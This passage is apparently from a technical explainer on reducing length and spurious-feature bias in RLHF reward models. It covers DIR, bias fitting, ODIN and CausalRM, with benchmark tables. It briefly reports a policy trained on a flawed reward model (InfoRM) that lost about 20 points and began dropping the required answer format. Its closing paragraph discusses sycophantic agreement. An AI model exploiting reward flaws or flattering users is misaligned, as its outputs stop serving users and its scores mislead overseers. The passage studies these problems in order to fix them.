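To test whether the length-corrected reward model leads to a better language model, the researchers also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The language model's average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, compared with 63.3% when it was trained with an existing open reward model. About three quarters of the rise to 66.2% came from TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark. In a separate comparison judged by another language model, the DIR-trained model beat the baseline 54.3% of the time. Its answers averaged 679 tokens and the baseline's averaged 754, so a simple preference for long answers would not explain the result.

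*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a correlation penalty. It fits a second model, with output $\hat r$, to the reward model's length bias and then minimises $L_{\text{pref}} + |\rho(r, \hat r)|$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. ODIN, a 2024 method described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), splits the score into a quality part and a length part and discards the length part before training the language model.

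### An adversary without bias annotations

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid naming the spurious attribute. Its method, CausalRM, divides the reward model's features into a "causal" part, which determines the score, and a "non-causal" part. An adversary is trained to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, and gradient reversal trains the features to make that prediction harder. Other loss terms limit the information in both parts and require the two together to reconstruct the original features.

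This adversary, unlike an attribute adversary, works on features that the score does not use, which leaves a gap in the argument. If length predicts preference in the training data, the adversary can use it, so gradient reversal pushes length out of the non-causal part. The ordinary loss rewards including length in the causal part, where it affects the score. Only the limit on information opposes this, and it does not distinguish length from quality.

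CausalRM nevertheless performed well. The researchers added a stock opening phrase to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected answers in training, then to 30% of both in testing. Compared with training and testing on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for a standard reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM. It fell by 4.0 points for InfoRM, which also limits information but has no adversary, so the limit alone may explain much of CausalRM's benefit.

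These experiments also show why accuracy on preference pairs is not enough. The table gives results on mathematical problems like those in training:

| Reward model | Accuracy on preference pairs | Final language model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard reward model, but the language model trained on InfoRM's scores was almost 20 points worse. That language model had begun to leave out the final answer in the required format. GoalRM, which trains its features to distinguish good from bad answers, did nearly as well as CausalRM.

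### When length is partly legitimate

Li and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer detailed answers and that detail takes more words, so length is partly a sign of quality, unlike a pasted background. They also report that the preferred texts in their training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707, so a general preference for length in the data cannot by itself explain why their standard reward model scored longer answers higher.

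In a simple model, an answer's length is the sum of detail $d$ and padding $p$, which are independent and have equal variance, and its quality is $d$. A perfect reward model has a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the better of two answers is also the longer one in three quarters of pairs. If a penalty forces the correlation with length to zero, the only possible linear score, up to scale, is $d - p$. Its correlation with quality is 0.71, the same as that of length alone. The penalised score also ranks an answer with $d = 2$ and $p = 1.5$ below one with $d = 1$ and $p = 0$, although the first contains twice as much detail.

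DIR's comparison of pairs with the same outcome does not fully solve this. A preferred answer with much more detail than its rival is more likely to be longer, so even the correct difference in scores gives some information about $b$. A strong penalty would push the reward model away from encoding how much better the answer is.

Agreement with the user raises a similar problem, because agreeing is correct when the user is right. The phrase in DIR's experiments was unrelated to whether the user was right, so a reward model could safely ignore it. To penalise real sycophancy without discouraging correct agreement, annotations would have to distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.
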